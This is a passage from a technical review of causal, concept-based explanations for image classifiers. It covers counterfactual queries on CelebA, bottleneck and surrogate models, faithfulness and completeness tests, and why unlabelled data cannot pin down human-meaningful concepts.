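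If her hair stays brown, we learn how the classifier reacts to the other signs of age, such as wrinkles, whereas if her hair may change as it would with age, we learn how the classifier would probably label her as an older woman. These answers can differ completely. For example, a classifier might use only hair and output "young" unless the hair is grey. Her age then has no effect on the label if her hair is held fixed, but it does if her hair may change and her age would have turned it grey.

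Both answers are true of the classifier. A developer needs the first to find out which cues the classifier uses. Someone checking how it treats older people needs the second, which also requires a model of how age affects hair.

### Pearl's three steps

A structural causal model is such a model. It gives each concept an equation,

concept = f(parents, u),

where the parents are the concepts that directly affect it, and u is a background condition that stands for everything else. Drawing an arrow from each parent to the concept it affects gives the causal graph. The computer scientist Judea Pearl showed how to answer counterfactual questions with these models.

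Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, use a causal graph of concepts for the faces in CelebA. In part of the graph, gender and "young" both affect "grey hair". Since all three concepts are binary, there are 16 possible rules for how the first two determine the third. The researchers allow five of these rules and estimate from the photos how common each is.

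| When the person has grey hair | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Never | 77.4% |
| Only if male and not young | 15.1% |
| Whenever not young | 7.1% |
| If male or not young | 0.3% |
| Always | 0.1% |

The first share is far too high for people in general, but grey hair is rare in CelebA. Pearl's three steps work as follows for a young woman without grey hair.

1. Infer the background condition. Her hair is not grey, which rules out "always". The other four rules remain possible and cover 99.9% of people.
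2. Change the variable. Set "young" to off, whatever would normally determine it.
3. Recompute what depends on it. Her hair turns grey under the third and fourth rules, which together cover 7.4% of people. The probability is 7.4/99.9, or about 7.4%.

For a young man without grey hair, the first step also rules out "if male or not young", and the probability is 22.2/99.6, or about 22.3%. The classifier that uses only hair would therefore change its label for about 7% of these women and 22% of these men, even though it doesn't use gender.

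The direction of the arrows also matters. Turning on "grey hair" does not make the woman older, because the arrow runs from age to hair.

### From a changed concept to a changed label

Bjøru and colleagues connect this causal model to an existing classifier through an image generator, StarGAN, which redraws a photo to match a given list of concepts. They trained the two classifiers they set out to explain, one for "young" and one for "attractive", each more than 80% accurate. They used the CelebA attributes that correlated most with each label as that classifier's vocabulary. They then used a program to generate a candidate causal graph from the data and a language model to set the direction of the arrows.

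To answer a query, the program changes a concept, works out how likely each setting of the affected concepts is, and draws a face for each setting. The probability of a new label is

Σ P(setting) × [1 if the classifier gives that face the new label, otherwise 0].

In one example, the program switches "young" off for a woman whom the classifier labels young. This may also turn her hair grey or give her glasses, so there are four possible faces. The classifier still labels her "young" if neither change occurs, but it labels the other three faces "old". The probability of a new label is therefore the probability that she has grey hair, glasses or both, which the paper gives as 12.1%. The table above gives 7.4% for grey hair, which implies about 5% for glasses if the two are independent. Holding hair and glasses fixed makes the probability of a new label zero.

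Bjøru and colleagues call the result the probability of sufficiency. It is the probability that changing a concept would be enough to produce a new label, given that the photo currently has neither the new concept value nor the new label. The table gives this probability for changing "young" to "old", averaged over the test photos to which each change applies.

| Change | Probability of sufficiency |
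|---|---|
| Add grey hair | 31.8% |
| Add glasses | 0.2% |
| Remove makeup | 0.0% |
| Switch "young" off, let hair and glasses change | 97.2% |
| Switch "young" off, hold hair and glasses fixed | 96.6% |

For "young", the causal graph adds only 0.6 percentage points, because the classifier labels most of the redrawn faces "old" even without grey hair or glasses. The query is also nearly circular, like C-VCE's smile test, because it makes a person look old and then checks whether the classifier outputs "old".

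Adding grey hair was enough for 58.0% of the men and 18.1% of the women, which may indicate a bias in the classifier. But Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that the generator draws grey hair poorly, probably because the training data contain so little of it. If it draws grey hair less convincingly on women, that could explain some of the difference.

The graph matters more for makeup. Among young women whom the classifier labelled not attractive, adding makeup was enough to change the label in 41.0% of cases when it could also affect the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows. With these held fixed, the figure was 35.3%.

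An answer that holds the other concepts fixed also depends on which concepts are in the vocabulary. If "young" is the only concept, changing it can alter every sign of age in the picture. If the vocabulary also lists every visible sign of age, holding those fixed leaves nothing for "young" to change. Bjøru and colleagues therefore prefer the total effect, which in principle stays the same however finely the concepts are divided.

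Bjøru and colleagues also compared their method with TCAV. For women labelled not attractive, a small step towards "arched eyebrows" raised the score for "attractive" in 99.5% of cases, while drawing arched eyebrows changed the label in only 3.4%. Both figures could be right, since TCAV considers only tiny steps. But removing arched eyebrows changed the label more often, in 8.5% of cases, which suggests that the two methods give opposite directions for the effect. They suspect that TCAV picks up other features that go with arched eyebrows.

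The generated faces are also an imperfect standard. Adding a "5 o'clock shadow" to young women labelled not attractive made the classifier label 13.9% of them attractive. This odd result suggests that the generator changes more than stubble. The generator can also draw only two ages, young and old, so a person who is nearly old can look younger in a redrawn photo even when "young" stays on.

### When a threshold hides the background condition

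CelebA records grey hair as yes or no, although hair turns grey gradually. Suppose greyness is measured on a scale with no upper limit. A young person's greyness equals a background condition u, which is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. For someone who is not young, greyness is u + 50. CelebA's "grey hair" label is yes when greyness is above 80.

| Background condition u | Label if young | Greyness if not young | Label if not young |
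|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Off | 70 | Off |
| 60 | Off | 110 | On |

Both people have the same label when young, but only one would have grey hair in old age. If we know only that a young person's label is off, u could be anything from 0 to 80. The label would turn on in old age if u is above 30, so the best answer is a probability of 50/80, or 62.5%. If we had recorded the greyness itself, we would know u and could answer with a definite yes or no.

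In *Interpretable Neural Causal Models with TRAM-DAGs*, Sick and Dürr (2025) give the example of school grades for a 100-metre run. Everyone who finishes within a certain range of times gets the same grade, so the grade doesn't reveal a student's exact time. They conclude that counterfactual questions about such variables have no unambiguous answer in general. Their method answers counterfactual questions only when every variable is continuous and each observed value corresponds to exactly one background condition.

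Bjøru and colleagues accept a probability as an answer, but the data may not determine that probability. In the greyness example, 20% of young people and 70% of the others have the label. The same percentages would occur if 20% of people had grey hair only when young, 70% only when not young, and 10% never. A young person without the label would then have a 70/80, or 87.5%, chance of grey hair later. A dataset with one photo of each person fits both accounts, and the probability could be anywhere from 62.5% to 87.5%.

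The second account is implausible for hair, which rarely regains its colour. Bjøru and colleagues exclude such cases by allowing only plausible rules. This assumption always gives the lowest probability that fits the data, which is probably why their estimate for the woman in the example, 12.1%, is at the bottom of their calculated range of 12.1% to 13.8%. For makeup, the range is 40.1% to 44.2%.

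These ranges are narrow, but Bjøru and colleagues warn that for rare observations they can extend from 0 to 1. One causal model could then give a probability of 0 and another a probability of 1, even though both fit the data equally well. Knowledge about the concepts, such as how hair changes with age, can narrow the range when more photos of the same kind cannot.

A concept detector's continuous score doesn't solve the problem, because it usually represents the detector's confidence. A score of 0.6 for "grey hair" can result from poor lighting as well as from hair that is only partly grey.

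### A concept graph inside the predictor

Bjøru and colleagues keep the causal graph outside the classifier. Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues instead built a bottleneck model with the graph inside it in *Causal Concept Embedding Models* (2024). They published the paper in 2025 as *Causal Concept Graph Models*.

The model computes a separate code from the photo for each concept. This code serves as the concept's background condition, and the model predicts each concept from its code and its parents. The class is another node in the graph. Training requires concept labels but not a list of arrows. It starts with arrow weights based on how well one label predicts another, adjusts them along with the rest of the network, and removes the weak ones. A penalty discourages the arrows from forming loops.

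Setting a concept then changes everything that depends on it. A user can also fix a second concept, which blocks any effect that would have passed through it. The user can therefore answer both questions about the woman's age with the same model, by switching "young" off with or without fixing her hair colour.

Dominici and colleagues report that the model generalises as well as networks without a visible causal structure. When a person corrects a concept, the concepts that depend on it can also improve, whereas in an ordinary bottleneck model the correction affects only the class.

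However, the codes might not work as background conditions. The code for hair should represent a person's tendency to go grey, but it could simply record the hair colour in the photo, because the model computes it from the photo and trains it to predict "grey hair". Switching "young" off might then have little effect on the predicted hair colour, even with an arrow between "young" and "grey hair".

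### A surrogate beside a black box

*DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a surrogate model to reproduce its score. The surrogate also computes a code from the image for each concept, but its training penalises dependence between the codes. This should help with the hair problem, because codes that merely recorded visible age and hair colour would be correlated.

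In the simpler version, the surrogate computes concept k as

cₖ = σ(bₖ + logit(uₖ) + Σ wⱼₖ logit(cⱼ)),

where uₖ is the code, the sum runs over the concept's parents, and each wⱼₖ is the strength of one arrow. The logit turns a probability into a raw score, and σ turns it back. A similar formula gives the classifier's score. Training learns the strengths, but the user has to supply the arrows, either from experts or from a causal discovery algorithm, which infers them from patterns in the data.

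Moreira and colleagues tested DiConStruct on a classifier that detects warblers in bird photos. They measured fidelity as 100% minus the average difference between the surrogate's score and the classifier's.

| Surrogate | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| DiConStruct, same arrow strengths for every photo | 94.3% |
| DiConStruct, arrow strengths vary by photo | 98.8% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 93.9% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 96.3% |

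The best fidelity figure is not very informative, because that version receives the classifier's score as an input. The simpler version does about as well as the bottleneck model, so adding a graph does not seem to reduce fidelity. But only about 13% of the photos show warblers, so a surrogate that always output zero would reach roughly 87% fidelity if the classifier's average score matched that share. High fidelity on ordinary photos also doesn't show that the graph's arrows are right, since different graphs can reproduce the same scores.

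DiConStruct's counterfactuals don't make full use of the graph either. Moreira and colleagues say they measure a concept's total effect, but they describe changing the concept while "leaving all the remaining concept predictions fixed". In their toy example about cardiac arrest, smoking affects cholesterol and weight. If smoking affected the predicted risk only through these two, the procedure as described would measure its effect as zero.

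In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) deliberately hold the other concepts fixed when they change one. Their CCW-Net adds a concept layer and a new output layer to a trained network. For each concept that is absent from an image, training replaces its representation with one that stands for "present", leaves the rest unchanged, and penalises any change in the output. It also encourages the concepts' separate contributions to add up to the total. This suits a user who wants to know what each concept contributes by itself. But the model has no causal links between concepts, so changing "young" could not affect "grey hair". Rountree and colleagues limit their causal claims to the layers they added.

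### Whose graph should it be?

A graph can describe how concepts affect each other in the world or how a model computes its answer. Dominici and colleagues aim to describe the model's computation. In their example, a model infers smoking from lung cancer and then predicts heart attacks from smoking. To find what this model would output without lung cancer, we have to follow the arrows in its own graph, including the one from lung cancer to smoking. The answer describes the model correctly, but it would be poor medical advice because in the world smoking causes lung cancer, not the reverse.

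De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, want the model's concept graph to match real causal relations. They point out that if a model uses both coughing and smoking to predict lung cancer, a reader may conclude that coughing less would lower the risk. They also criticise the graphs learned by Dominici and colleagues' method for capturing only associations. Their criticism of DiConStruct is that it relies on observational data alone and may not match the classifier it explains.

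Observational data often do not determine the direction of an arrow between two concepts. De Felice and colleagues therefore ask a language model with access to relevant documents about each undecided pair ten times and take the most common answer. The bottleneck model then predicts each concept from its parents in the resulting graph. Repeating the question reduces random errors, but not consistent errors in the documents or the language model. If there are consistent errors, the explanation would still describe the bottleneck model's computation correctly but would misrepresent how the concepts depend on one another in the world.

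For an ordinary image classifier that is already in use, the arrows between concepts should describe the world, including how a person's hair would change with age. The classifier itself should then label the changed image, because the aim is to find out how its label would change. Bjøru and colleagues take this approach. If the question is about concepts inside the network, the arrows should come from the network. *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* proposed learning them by intervening on the network, which is more direct than inferring them from correlations between labels.

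A wrong graph can change the answer even if the classifier and the generator work perfectly. In the attractiveness example, if makeup does not affect the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows, the correct figure is 35.3% rather than 41.0%. The calculated range of 40.1% to 44.2% does not cover this error, because it allows for different equations but assumes that the arrows are correct.

The choice of arrows can also hide discrimination. *Causal Inference with Deep Causal Graphs* (2020) warns that people could use a wrong graph to conceal a biased algorithm. Suppose a classifier gives higher attractiveness scores to people who wear makeup. Bjøru and colleagues include an arrow from gender to makeup, so part of gender's effect on the score passes through makeup. Without that arrow, switching gender would leave makeup unchanged, and the explanation would omit this part of the effect even though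 the classifier still treated men and women the same way as before.

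## How faithful the counterfactual answers are

Even with the right causal graph, an answer can be true of a different network from the one the person asked about. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), a paper on language models, defines faithfulness in a way that also suits image classifiers. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the effect it implies each concept has on the output matches the actual effect of changing that concept. The actual effects are hard to measure for photographs, since nobody can change only the stripes of a photographed zebra. Researchers therefore use several less direct tests, and a wrong explanation can pass any of them.

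### Which network the answer describes

Tran and colleagues run the whole, unchanged classifier on a generated picture, as do Bjøru and colleagues, so their answers are true of the original classifier, at least for that picture. But the picture may differ from the photo in ways other than the change being asked about. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) makes this criticism of counterfactual methods that depend on a pretrained decoder. Bjøru and colleagues note that switching "young" off also makes wrinkles and under-eye bags more likely.

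Gat and colleagues rebuild one layer from bits, and CounTEX translates activations into CLIP's space and back, so their answers describe the classifier with one of its layers replaced. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite overwrite neurons directly, which needs no translation but may create a combination of activations that no photo would produce. DiConStruct's answers are further removed from the classifier because they come from a separate surrogate model.

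The Neural Concept Binder, the concept bottleneck models and the causal concept graph model of Dominici and colleagues all compute the class from the concepts. A counterfactual answer from one of these models is therefore exactly true of that model from the concept layer onwards, but it might not be true of other classifiers, including one that the model replaces.

### Agreement and completeness

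If a method rebuilds a layer or trains a surrogate, we can check whether the substitute gives the same labels as the original model. Gat and colleagues found 98% agreement for "smiling". However, a substitute with high agreement on ordinary photos could still answer every counterfactual query wrongly.

In the earlier example of a classifier that uses dry grass and a surrogate that uses stripes, suppose that 480 of 1,000 photos show both, 480 show neither, 20 show only stripes and 20 show only grass. The classifier and surrogate agree on 960 photos, or 96%. Yet removing the stripes from the 480 photos that show both changes the surrogate's label every time and never changes the classifier's.

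Completeness is the share of the network's prediction that the concepts recover. One can measure it as

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing).

For Gat and colleagues' "big lips" bits, this comes to about 68%, assuming that guessing means always answering "no" and that the test photos have the same mix as the ones they counted. A low value means the network must be using something the concepts leave out.

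A high completeness score is less informative than a low one. If a list has only one concept, and that concept's value is the network's own zebra score, the list recovers every prediction and is perfectly complete. But if someone names the concept "stripes" after looking at the photos with the highest values, the explanation will be wrong whenever the network uses grass. Leakage can raise completeness in the same way.

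### Changing the label without changing the concept

The flip rate counts label changes, so it seems closer to what a counterfactual explanation claims, but imperceptible changes can also flip labels. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed such explanations, calls the smallest label-changing perturbation of an image "a counterfactual by a different name".

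Suppose a classifier adds up 60,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and outputs "zebra" if the total is above zero. A program takes a zebra photo that scores 2 and moves every pixel by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, in whichever direction lowers the score. The total falls by 60,000 × 0.01 / 255, or about 2.35, so the label changes although the photo looks the same. If the program also fades the stripes slightly, the edit will look like evidence that stripes mattered, even though fading them contributed almost nothing to the label change.

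*Semantics and explanation* (2020) describes perturbations that remain adversarial even though they are easy to notice and affect few parts of the input. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) found that tiny, unrealistic changes often score well on the usual measures. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) warns that even a search restricted to realistic images can exploit small irregularities in a classifier that do not reflect its general behaviour, and lists DiME among the methods that have no safeguard against this.

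Bender and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful counterfactual. The image must be realistic, nearby realistic images must also get the new label, and the change must point in the direction to which the classifier is most sensitive. The pixel change in the example fully meets the direction condition, so ruling out such changes depends heavily on realism. They say that these conditions cannot be checked directly for images, so they use a second classifier as a substitute.

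A second classifier can be used to check counterfactuals in two ways. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proposes an "oracle score", the share of generated images on which the explained classifier and a second one agree. Taken literally, the formula would give a high score to a generator that changed nothing, because two good classifiers usually agree on an unedited photo. Bender and colleagues count only the images that flip the explained classifier's prediction, and report the share of these that also flip the second one's. Unedited images then no longer raise the score, but a method that flips one image in a hundred can still score 100%, so the flip rate has to be reported too.

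Checking faithfulness with a second classifier can also produce the wrong result. If both classifiers learned to rely on dry grass, both may change their label when an edit removes the grass along with the stripes, and the explanation "because of the stripes" passes the check. If only the explained classifier relies on grass, an edited image that correctly shows this will fail the check because the second classifier still outputs "zebra".

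### Changing one concept at a time

A query about stripes should change only the stripes and any properties that depend on them. *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2025) tests something close to this. The paper adds a new network, VisCoIN, to a trained classifier and a trained image generator, leaving both unchanged. VisCoIN finds unnamed concepts in the classifier's hidden layers and computes the class from a weighted sum of them. Another component translates the concepts into the generator's latent code, so a person can increase one concept and see the redrawn image.

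To test consistency, Parekh and colleagues made two versions of each picture in a set, one with a concept set to twice its highest value and one with it set to zero. They then trained a small classifier to tell the versions apart and tested it on new pictures. Averaged over all concepts, it was right 85.5% of the time for faces, 85.0% for birds and 82.7% for cars, compared with 50% for guessing. An earlier method, FLINT, reached 82.6%, 72.6% and 70.0%.

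The consistency test shows that a concept changes different pictures in a similar way, but not that it changes only one property. Increasing the concept that Parekh and colleagues call "eye squint" also increased the beard. A concept that always changed both would pass the test. If it changed the classifier's answer from "young" to "old", a user who had noticed only the squint would give the wrong reason for the change.

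They also measured faithfulness by setting the most relevant concepts to zero, redrawing the picture and running VisCoIN on the result. At the lowest threshold for relevance, the predicted class's probability fell by a median of 0.27 for faces, 0.25 for birds and 0.16 for cars. Removing the same number of random concepts lowered it by only about 0.03. At higher thresholds, earlier methods did better on faces, while VisCoIN remained clearly better on birds and cars.

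VisCoIN therefore uses the relevant concepts, but the test does not run the original classifier. The faithfulness score also depends on the redrawn pictures. During training, Parekh and colleagues reward pictures that the original classifier labels the same way as the photo. Increasing this reward improved the score but made the pictures less similar to the photos.

### When a discrete code snaps back

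A test designed for continuous codes can miss the effect of a discrete concept altogether. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* compares six kinds of VAE on five datasets, with three training runs for each combination. It measures a concept's effect by varying one number in the code from −3 to 3 and recording how much the reconstructed image changes. One of the six, a VQ-VAE, replaces each part of its code with the nearest entry from a stored list.

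For example, suppose the list contains (0, 0) and (5, 5), and the current entry is (0, 0). Changing the first number to 3 gives (3, 0), which is 3 away from (0, 0) and about 5.4 away from (5, 5). The code returns to (0, 0), the nearer entry, so the picture does not change. Replacing (0, 0) with (5, 5) might change the picture completely.

| Data | Average effect, VQ-VAE | Average effect, continuous VAEs |
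|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.2 | 5.0–8.2 |
| 3DShapes | 9.4 | 18.8–22.9 |
| MPI3D | 1.7 | 2.6–4.8 |
| CelebA | 2.3 | 14.5–15.9 |
| SmallNORB | 1.8 | 2.4–3.5 |

The paper describes the VQ-VAE's effect as nearly zero on every dataset, which is true of dSprites but not of 3DShapes. The VQ-VAE reconstructs the images well, so its code contains information about them.

The paper's measure of an effect's concentration errs in the opposite direction. On dSprites, it is about 0.19 for the continuous codes and over 200,000 for the VQ-VAE, because hardly any pixels changed. A concept with almost no effect can therefore appear extremely specific. Flipping a whole bit, as Gat and colleagues do, or replacing a symbol in the Neural Concept Binder avoids both problems. The paper also measures changes in pictures without using a classifier, so even a large effect would not show that a concept influences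 a label.

### Ranking concepts by their effect on the output

A concept can make sense to a person without being one that the network uses. Fel, Picard and colleagues, in *CRAFT* (2023), tried to guard against this with a better measure of importance. CRAFT takes images to which a classifier gives the same label, crops them at random, and records the activations of one layer for each crop. It then splits the table of activations A into two smaller tables without negative numbers,

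A ≈ U Wᵀ.

Each column of W is a concept, and each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one crop.

To measure importance, the program multiplies each amount by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the remaining layers. If Mᵢ is the multiplier for concept i, the concept's total Sobol index is

Sᵢ = (average variance of the output when only Mᵢ varies) / (variance when all multipliers vary).

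For a photo with both stripes and hooves, the toy zebra score of 3 × stripes + 1 × hooves − 2 gives stripes an index of 0.9 and hooves an index of 0.1, because variance grows with the square of the weight. The index also captures joint effects. If the score were stripes × hooves, each concept would have an index of 4/7, and the total would exceed 1 because both indices include the interaction. However, the index still gives hooves a share in the original formula, as occlusion does.

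Fel and colleagues tested the ranking on more than 100,000 images by removing the most important concepts and measuring the effect on the class score. The score fell faster when they ranked concepts by Sobol index than by TCAV. This is partly expected, since both the index and the test measure how the output responds to reducing a concept. The test also uses rebuilt activations, so it does not measure what the factorisation has lost. *FACE* (2025) criticises CRAFT and similar methods for rebuilding activations without considering how the classifier uses them, and trains the factorisation to preserve the classifier's predictions as well.

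An experiment with people provides more independent evidence. Participants studied images together with a network's labels and explanations, then predicted its labels for new images. For a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, they were right 94% of the time after seeing CRAFT's explanations, 82% after seeing Grad-CAM's heat maps, and 62% without explanations. For pictures of leaves, they were right 86% of the time with CRAFT and 75% without explanations, but some heat maps did nearly as well as CRAFT. For two species of fox, participants did worse with CRAFT (52%) than without explanations (60%).

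The husky result suggests that CRAFT can show people what a network relies on when the network has a simple bias. But people predicted labels only for ordinary images. They could have done so using a concept that merely accompanies the real cause, just as the stripe-based surrogate agreed with the grass-based classifier.

### Checking the answer on an edited photo

The most direct test is to edit the photo with a separate program and run the complete classifier on the result. This doesn't require reconstructing the classifier, and the edit doesn't come from the method under test. But the edit can change too much. Suppose the program replaces a zebra's stripes with brown fur and also gives it a horse's long mane. If the classifier relies on the mane, the label will change and the explanation "because of the stripes" will wrongly appear correct. Editing only the mane would reveal the mistake.

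Failures are also ambiguous. When Canizales and colleagues removed concepts from an image and its label didn't change, the fault could have been in either the edits or the concept directions.

The table shows which tests each case's main results include. A dash means none of that type. Models that compute the class from concepts have no earlier classifier to agree with, so their accuracy is the closest thing to completeness.

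| Case | Agreement with the original | Change of output | Confined to one concept | Completeness | Independent edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary codes in a hidden layer | Same label before the flip | Flip rate inside the network | – | Accuracy from rebuilt activations | Six examples |
| Binary concepts with a causal effect | – | Transitions on generated pictures | Inspection of pictures | Mutual information with the label | – |
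| Neural Concept Binder | Not applicable | – | Inspection of pictures | Accuracy from symbols | – |
| Concept bottleneck model | Not applicable | Error after corrections | – | Accuracy against a standard network | – |
| Counterfactual bottleneck model | Not applicable | Validity of new concept values | Number of concepts changed | Accuracy against an ordinary bottleneck | – |
| Named concepts for a trained classifier | Distance between activations (CounTEX) | Expected changes after overwriting neurons | Probes for related concepts | – | CounTEX; Canizales and colleagues |
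| Causal concept model | Score differences (DiConStruct) | Probability of sufficiency (Bjøru and colleagues) | Comparison with other concepts held fixed | Accuracy of the causal concept graph model | – |

The cases with the strongest control over their concepts have the least evidence from edited images. More of this evidence would not be hard to collect for the Neural Concept Binder, because a program renders its scenes and could change one property of one object exactly.

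### Data and classifiers with known rules

All these tests would be easier to interpret if researchers knew the classifier's true rule. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) reviews ways to build classifiers whose rules are known. One is to write the classifier as a set of rules instead of training it. Another, for images, is to define the output as a function of measured properties, such as the area of a region or how often a pattern occurs.

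It is more common to know only the rule that determines the correct labels, which a trained network may not have learned. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, for example, selects the expert rule that best fits an image's predicted class and concepts, and tests how often this is the rule the image satisfies. If a classifier recognised green bees by the flowers they sit on, the method could still correctly select the rule about a green head, because separate detectors supply the concepts. That rule would not describe how the classifier recognised the bee. The paper states that the selected rule does not reconstruct the classifier's decision process.

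*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures of fictional robots whose body parts determine their type through a known formula. An ordinary network identified the type correctly 88% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model with different lists of concepts, before and after the researchers set every uncertain concept to its true value.

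| Concepts | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the true formula | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Those that annotators would list from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The annotators' list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Chosen by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

The sample contained only six of the ten foot shapes, so the annotators' list lacks the others. For 40% of the test robots, every foot concept is "absent", even though the general shape of the feet matters. A query about these robots' feet cannot get a good answer, because the model has no foot value to change. After full correction, the model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

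With the automatically produced concept lists, replacing the model's concept scores with true values lowered its accuracy. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each of the model's scores to 0 or 1 instead. Rounding didn't change whether any concept counted as present or absent, but accuracy dropped by a similar amount, so the models had been relying on leaked information in the unrounded scores. This check is easy to run and useful for any model that answers on/off queries, because an intervention that leaves every concept as it was should not change the class.

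Knowing the true formula also lets us find errors that have little effect on accuracy. The true weight for "has knees" is negative. When Skirzyński and colleagues required it to be zero or more, the model learned a weight of zero, and training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%. This model would answer that removing a robot's knees changes nothing, which is wrong about the robots although it accurately describes the model.

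Another result is relevant to methods that look for concepts in hidden layers. One of the tested models represents each concept with a longer code. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet predicted the general foot shape from these codes with 99% accuracy, while probes trained on familiar feet were only 30% to 90% accurate on the same robots. The codes contained the foot shape, but the class predictor had learned from familiar feet and made little use of it. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) draws the same distinction between the information in a representation and the information a model uses.

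The robot benchmark covers only models with built-in concepts. The closest equivalent for a trained classifier is de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite's train drawings, although the rules also guided the choice of neurons in that work.

### Built-in concepts or a different model

Parekh and colleagues prefer built-in concepts, citing criticism that post-hoc explanations lack robustness and faithfulness. A stronger view is that only built-in concepts can be faithful. A good reason for this view is that setting a concept in a bottleneck model and recomputing the class uses the model's own calculation, without rebuilding or translating anything.

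But the guarantee covers only the step from concept values to class. The value called "stripes" may still depend on things other than stripes, and the rounding experiment with the robots shows how severe this problem can be. A built-in model can therefore give an exact answer about how changing a value would affect the class, even when the value is mislabeled.

The other objection is that the explanation applies to VisCoIN rather than the original classifier. On birds, VisCoIN is 79.4% accurate and the original classifier is 80.6% accurate, but they could disagree on as many as 40% of the photos if they made their mistakes on different ones. The real figure is probably much lower because VisCoIN learned to imitate the classifier, though similar accuracy alone doesn't show that it is. An explanation from VisCoIN may therefore not help someone challenge the original classifier's label.

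This objection no longer applies if people use the built-in model to make the decisions. With VisCoIN, accuracy would drop by 1.1 percentage points on birds and 2.4 on cars, which many users might accept. If the original classifier must be kept, a post-hoc answer that is confirmed on independently edited photos is better evidence about that classifier than an exact answer about its replacement.

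## How well learned concepts match human categories

An edited photo can confirm that a classifier's label depends on a concept, but the explanation still misleads a person who misunderstands what the concept covers. There is a mathematical reason not to expect that a network that learns to describe images compactly will always learn properties that people have words for.

### Why unlabelled images do not settle the concepts

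In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) studied methods meant to recover the separate factors behind a set of images, such as an object's colour and size, from the images alone. They proved that this is impossible in general without assumptions about both the model and the data.

To see why, suppose that two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, determine every picture, and that each follows a standard normal distribution. Now define

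u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2.

The new factors, u₁ and u₂, are also independent and normal, and they determine z₁ and z₂. A generator that starts from u₁ and u₂ can therefore produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. But changing z₁ alone changes both u₁ and u₂, so a code that separates one pair mixes up the other. One cannot tell from the pictures which pair is the true one, however many one collects. The theorem extends this result to any set of two or more independent continuous factors, which always has infinitely many such alternatives.

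The theorem does not cover on/off concepts, but they can have the same problem. Suppose that large striped, small striped, large plain and small plain animals are equally common. The concepts "striped" and "large" describe them completely, but so do "striped" and a mixed concept that is on for large striped animals and small plain ones. In both pairs, the concepts are independent and each is on for half the animals. But turning off the mixed concept while keeping "striped" fixed makes a striped animal small and a plain animal large, and a person looking at examples of the mixed concept would struggle to name it.

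Assuming that the switches are independent can settle this case. If 30% of the animals are striped and, independently, 30% are large, the odd switch is on for 30% of the striped animals and 70% of the plain ones. It therefore depends on "striped", and a method that searches for independent switches would reject it. This works only if the real properties are independent too, and Tran and colleagues argued that concepts useful for classification usually aren't.

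Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets of simple images. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the true factors, according to *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020). The training settings and the random starting point mattered more. Settings that had worked well on one dataset beat a random choice on another only 59.3% of the time, and the quantities monitored during training were largely uncorrelated with success. The researchers found no way to identify good runs without labels.

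They suggest using a small number of labels, or weaker information about the factors, such as groups of images that share a property. A method can also build in a preference about what concepts should look like, as Tran and colleagues did when they favoured changes that resemble pen strokes.

### Measuring the match

The most direct measure of concept alignment is how often a learned symbol agrees with a labelled attribute. But high agreement can hide a merged category, as with a hypothetical symbol that is on for every blue object and every purple one.

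| True colour | Objects | Symbol on | Correct if the symbol means "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Purple | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Other | 780 | 0 | 780 |

The symbol predicts "blue" with 98% accuracy but wrongly labels every purple object as blue. If someone asks what a classifier would output for a purple object "if it were not blue", the program will switch the symbol off and return an answer, even though the object is not blue.

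Other measures test for one-to-one correspondence between symbols and properties. The mutual information gap takes the symbol that reveals most about a property and subtracts what the next-best symbol reveals:

gap = [I(best symbol; colour) − I(second-best symbol; colour)] / H(colour),

where H(colour) is the total uncertainty about the colour. Counting "other" as one colour, the symbol in the table provides 0.76 of the 0.86 bits. If no other symbol carries colour information, the gap is 0.89, close to the maximum of 1. A different measure, modularity, tests whether each symbol depends on at most one property. This symbol would get a perfect score, provided that colour is unrelated to the objects' other properties. Both measures can detect colour information in the wrong place, but they are poor at detecting a symbol that merges two colours.

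*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) found that measures of disentanglement do not always agree on which codes separate the factors of variation well, so a single score is weak evidence that learned concepts match human categories. These measures also require a record of every image's true properties, which mostly limits them to rendered scenes.

Researchers can instead ask people to name a concept or to sort new images by it. This tests directly whether people can use the concept, but they can overlook a merged category too. Someone who looks at ten random examples of the symbol in the table has about a 38% chance of seeing no purple object. A user of the Neural Concept Binder could repair a faulty symbol by revising its stored examples, but only after noticing the fault.

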